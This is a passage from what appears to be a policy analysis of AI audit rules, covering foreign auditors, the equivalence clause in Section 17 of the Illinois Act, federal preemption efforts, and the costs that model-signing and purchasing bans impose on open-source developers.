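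AI audits would probably have to start the same way, with a few allied countries and a short list of well-defined tests. A German laboratory could check whether a product stores passwords safely and expect an American laboratory to agree, but two AI auditors might disagree about what "adequate cybersecurity" means or how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. Common Criteria certificates also apply to a particular version of a product, which is a bigger limitation for models that change every month.

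#### Shared testing of AI models

Government institutes have begun comparing their tests of AI models. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, institutes from several countries tested AI agents, including on hacking. In 2026, CAISI and AISI each published tests of Chinese open-weight models. A joint test of the same model with the same tools would show more clearly whether the two institutes could rely on each other's results.

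Borders are less of an obstacle to auditing when a model's weights are public. AISI could test Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission from its developer, Moonshot AI, and anyone else can repeat the tests. But an auditor needs the company's cooperation to find out whether it protects its computers or where it got its training data, because the weights don't show either.

#### Secrets and foreign auditors

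Governments may not want foreigners to audit their most important AI companies, since the auditors could learn how to steal the weights. The Illinois Act doesn't let a developer withhold materials that its auditor reasonably needs, even if the auditor is a foreign firm. But to protect US national security, the developer can control how the auditor handles them, for example by letting the auditor read them only on the developer's premises. American export rules could also require a licence before a company shows controlled technology to a foreign auditor, even in an office in California.

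China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If an American attorney general demanded an audit file from a Chinese developer, the developer might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Pressure can sometimes overcome a country's resistance to foreign inspections, as it did with financial audits. For more than a decade, China prevented American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American regulators announced that December that they had gained full access.

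Chinese companies wanted to stay on the exchanges, so the threat of removal was serious. A similar threat might persuade an AI developer that sells services to American businesses, but it would have less effect on one that only publishes weights.

#### Section 17 of the Illinois Act

A developer can't automatically use an audit passed elsewhere to comply with the Illinois Act. Section 17, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but has no similar provision for European rules or those of another state. An auditor could still use a European evaluator's report as evidence, but would have to reach its own conclusions about compliance.

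Illinois's emergency management agency has to designate the federal rules that qualify. These rules must address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the state's, and their requirements for reporting serious incidents must be at least as strict. They must also require independent audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. This is slightly more than Illinois requires, because the state's own audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting.

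No federal rule appears to qualify yet, since none requires frontier developers to undergo audits. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, might qualify if Congress passed it with strong enough rules on reporting incidents. A developer that wanted to use the federal rules would declare this to the agency and save the cost of a second audit. If it then broke those rules, it would also violate the Illinois Act, and Illinois could still sue it.

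### Federal attempts to override state laws

Section 17 may never matter if Congress overrides the Illinois Act. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September on a draft bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft could give the country stronger protection than the Illinois Act, which doesn't let officials block a model. But an override wouldn't have to meet Section 17's conditions, so Congress could also replace the audits with something weaker.

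In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a large budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. One likely argument is that Illinois is regulating companies in California, where most of the large developers are. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states produced nearly all of the pork. States might therefore be able to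 defend rules for AI models offered to their own residents.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden the state laws, so developers still have to prepare for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws have nearly identical definitions. OpenAI supports similar state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". At least for frontier models, the similarity weakens the argument that developers face a confusing mix of state rules, with the audit requirement as the main exception.

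### The burden on small and open-source developers

A volunteer who makes a quantized model can sign it with free software in a few minutes, and a hub could do it automatically. Signing becomes much more burdensome if a government accepts only certain certificate authorities. A student in Kenya might then have to pay for a certificate or prove her identity to a foreign company before sharing a model. Many volunteers would probably stop publishing or move to a hub that didn't require this.

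In return, users could spot impostors more easily if they knew which signer to expect. The rule would hardly affect criminals who wanted GLM-5.3, since they could download it from another site and ignore the signature. A government could get much of the benefit by requiring large developers to sign their own releases and letting volunteers use automatic signatures from the hub.

Purchasing bans put more of the burden on small companies that build products. Replacing a model can take months, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. A start-up might accept a weaker model to win government contracts, or give up those contracts to stay competitive elsewhere. Better alternatives would make a ban easier to obey. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)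 describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

These costs seem easier to justify for software that handles military plans or tax records than for a local library's chatbot. A backdoor in a sensitive system could do serious damage, and the government can insist on seeing the model's full history. A small supplier could avoid much of the work if the government published a list of models whose origins it had already checked, with each file's hash.

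Requiring a full audit from every open-source developer would be much harder to defend. Even the cheapest audit Brundage and colleagues describe would cost more than most volunteer projects could afford, and a foreign developer could keep publishing without one. Governments could instead test the most capable open-weight models themselves, as AISI and CAISI already do. Volunteers would pay nothing, and the results would cover Zhipu's model as well as Amazon's.
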